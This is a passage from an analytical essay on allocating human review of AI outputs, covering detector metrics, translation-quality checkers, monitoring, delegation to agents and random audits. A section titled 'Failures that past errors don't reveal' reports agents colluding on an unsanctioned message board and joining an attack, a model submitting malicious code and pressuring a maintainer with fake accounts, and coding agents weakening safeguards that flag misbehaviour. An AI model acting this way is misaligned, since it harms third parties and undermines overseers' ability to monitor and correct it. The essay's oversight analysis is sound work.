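A perfect system scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that a system that gives every passage the same label gets 0 by convention, however common that label is. This is an advantage over accuracy, because a system that rejects every passage is useless but would be 70% accurate if 70% of passages contained errors.

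But MCC gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which an operator usually can't do. For example, two detectors might examine 1,000 passages, 300 of which are error-free.

| | Cautious detector | Generous detector |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free passages passed | 180 | 280 |
| Passages with errors passed | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Passed passages that contain errors | 10% | 30% |

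The generous detector has the higher MCC, but it lets six times as many faulty passages through. An operator who publishes whatever the detector passes should look first at the last row. The organisers also planned to report precision, from which an operator can calculate the figure in that row.

In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a cautious detector that passed translations that seemed correct, so that a slower system would search only the rest for errors. On older WMT test sets for Chinese–English and English–German, the detector held back 93.5% and 95.0% of the translations with errors. Of the translations it passed, 90.7% and 93.0% were error-free.

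Its overall accuracy was only 52.2% and 64.9%, because it also held back most of the good translations. Together, these figures imply that it passed about 23% and 29% of all translations. An operator who didn't review those would save roughly a quarter of the work. Of the unreviewed translations, 7% to 9% would contain an error, compared with 33% to 40% of all translations. That error rate may be acceptable for hotel reviews but not for medicine leaflets. The true error rates may be higher, since WMT's annotators can miss most of the errors that highly skilled translators find.

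In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) based their entry on the idea that different errors require different evidence. In three separate prompts, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the source and the translation to check the meaning, only the translated passage to check the language, and the whole translated document to check that names and terms stayed the same. They counted a passage as error-free if no error remained after all three checks.

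The document check changed the scores of 10.1% of passages, but changed whether a passage was labelled error-free in only 0.7%. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the model's difficulty tracking names and terms through a long document. They had to discard the mildest inconsistencies the model reported because it often mistook ordinary grammatical endings for a change of term. A detector of this kind may therefore approve each passage in a document but miss conflicts between them.

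The human annotations weren't available when Kim and colleagues wrote, so they couldn't measure how often their labels were right. Their ranking of all the translation sources by score is a reason for caution. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been more polished, but the model may also give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source. In that case, it would send good but freer translations to reviewers unnecessarily.

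A detector of this kind has to read every output, so its cost matters. *Pterodactyl* (Y., 2026) describes an entry for the same task that was designed to keep costs very low by using cheaper models and shorter prompts, for operators who need to sort large volumes.

### When monitoring or abstention does better than review

Monitoring suits errors that are rare but spread over many outputs. In the translation service, each review of ordinary text prevents only 0.04 units of harm. Suppose a program checks all 9,000 ordinary outputs for signs such as missing numbers, and flags 60% of the errors and 1% of the correct outputs. It would flag 27 errors and about 90 correct outputs. If reviewers fix 80% of the flagged errors, they prevent 216 units of harm in 117 reviews, or 1.85 per review, which is 46 times as much as without the program.

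Whether monitoring works depends on how many false alarms the program raises. If it flagged 5% of the correct outputs, reviewers would have to check 475 cases to prevent the same harm, and the value would fall to 0.45 per review. Monitoring also helps only if someone can still stop or undo the harm after the flag, as when a bank holds a suspicious payment for an hour.

Abstention is the better choice when an error is likely, reviewers would probably miss it, and the output is fairly easy to do without. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and having a person translate the text from scratch costs 8, including the harm from the translator's own errors. The table shows the expected total cost per output.

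| Kind of output | Release | Review | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.05 | 1.01 | 8 |
| Rare terms | 5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Long documents | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The operator should release the ordinary text, review the rare terms and have the model abstain on the long documents. A better check could make abstention unnecessary. If reviewers could catch 70% of the errors in long documents at a cost of 2 units each, review would be the cheapest option, at 6.5 units in total.

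These comparisons assume that the operator can pay for more staff time. If staff time is strictly limited, reviewing long documents would be a better use of it than translating from scratch. Reviewing a long document prevents 3.0 units of harm, even with its poor catch rate. A translation from scratch prevents 15 units but takes as long as eight reviews, so it prevents about 1.9 units in the time of one review. Having the model abstain still makes sense if the customer can wait or go without the translation.

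A model that decides for itself whether to abstain needs a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that sets this threshold the same way Chow's rule does, based on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to no answer.

### Success by type of task

The type of task is often the easiest sign to use, because an operator knows it before any work begins. OpenAI's coding agents succeed 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models.

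A version of the review rule shows when it pays to give such a task to an agent. Let T be the time a person would need to do the task, r the time needed to check the agent's work, and s the agent's chance of success. If the check is reliable and a failed attempt is worthless, the person spends r + (1 − s) × T on average. That is less than T when

s > r ÷ T

If a model succeeds 25% of the time, delegating a task to it saves time only if checking the result takes less than a quarter as long as doing the task. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, delegation would save 15 minutes on average. If the check took an hour, it would lose 15 minutes. With a success rate of 79%, delegating the same task would save nearly two hours with the half-hour check and about an hour and 20 minutes with the hour-long check.

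Success rates alone don't show how closely people should watch each task, though. An agent that overlooks a fault in a training run could waste weeks of computing, while tests may expose most bad serving code before anyone uses it. To decide how much to review, an overseer would also need to know how often agents hand over wrong work that looks right. The 21% figure doesn't measure this, because it counts every task the agent failed to finish alone, including obvious failures such as stopping to ask for help.

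The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI warned that the increase can't be attributed entirely to better models, because people may have changed what they gave the agents. For the same reason, an operator who starts giving agents harder tasks of a familiar type shouldn't expect the same success rate.

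### Failures that past errors don't reveal

The main objection to this approach is that it relies on errors somebody has seen. An operator can't estimate the rate of a failure that has happened once or never, and may never count a failure that a model conceals on purpose.

An operator who had carefully sorted a model's coding errors would probably have had no category for the failures in two 2026 incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code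 to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Agents can also interfere with the checks. EconoTimes notes an OpenAI incident report from October 20 about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. The review rule assumes the checker's catch rate is fixed, which is false if the system under review can lower it.

Even ordinary errors can be missed if people review only what the rule selects. In the translation service, nobody reviews ordinary text, so nobody would notice if its translations got worse. Suppose an update makes the model drop the word "not" in 3% of ordinary outputs, and each such error causes 50 units of harm. The total would be 13,500 units a week, more than everything in the original example combined, yet the reviewers' records would show nothing unusual.

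### Random audits

The usual answer is to reserve some reviews for a random sample of the outputs that the rule skips. The translation service could review all 800 outputs with rare terms and use its last 100 reviews on a random sample of the other 9,200. The harm prevented would fall from 3,900 units to about 3,610, but reviewers with a catch rate of 0.8 would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one dropped "not" in the first week.

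The operator has to weight the results. Each audited output represents 92 that the rule would skip, so one error found in the audit suggests about 92 errors among the skipped outputs, or about 115 if reviewers catch only 80% of errors. Adding the audit's errors to those from the rare terms without weighting them would make the skipped outputs look much safer than they are.

Audits detect fairly common failures well but often miss rare ones. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of finding no failures in n audited outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 3,000 outputs and a rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so an operator who finds no failures in 3,000 audits can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A system that produces a million outputs a month could still fail on 1,000 of them. As a rule of thumb, when audits find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3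 divided by the number of outputs audited. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million audits with no failures.

This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they catch only one in five, 3,000 clean audits are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.5%. For malicious code that a capable model has written to look harmless, the catch rate could be close to zero, in which case a clean audit would provide almost no evidence of safety. Failures may also come in groups. When hundreds of agents act together, 3,000 outputs from a quiet week aren't 3,000 independent tests.

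One advantage of auditing real work over staging tests is that the model has no information about which outputs people will check, provided the operator picks them afterwards. But when failures are too rare or too well hidden to sample, the operator has to limit the damage in other ways, such as withholding an agent's access to payments or to other people's computers.

### Measuring again for each new model

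At 100 audits a week, the translation service would need 30 weeks to collect 3,000. By then it may well have changed models, in which case the older audits would describe a model it no longer uses. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measure would nearly quadruple in that time at their recent growth rate.

A new model can change which outputs should be reviewed first, even if it is better at everything. Suppose it makes errors in 2% of outputs with rare terms instead of 10%, while its error rate on long documents hardly falls. Reviewing an output with a rare term then prevents 0.9 units of harm, compared with 3.0 for a long document. The service would prevent 1,020 units of harm if it kept its old plan and 1,230 if it reviewed all the long documents first.

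Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, argue for measuring each leading model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, because a model can match experts on difficult tasks yet fail at others that most people find easy. An overall score can't show which kinds of output have improved, but measuring each kind separately need not take long. In a sample of 200 outputs with rare terms, the operator would expect about 20 errors from the old model and four from the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

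The catch rate and the warning signs also need new measurements. A better model's errors may be more plausible and so harder for reviewers to spot. Newly planted errors can test this only if they resemble the new model's mistakes. Confidence thresholds that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one. Difficulty predictions are also more accurate for some models than for others. In tests by Proietti and colleagues, Sentinel-src predicted Gemini 1.5 Pro's results less well than those of most other systems.
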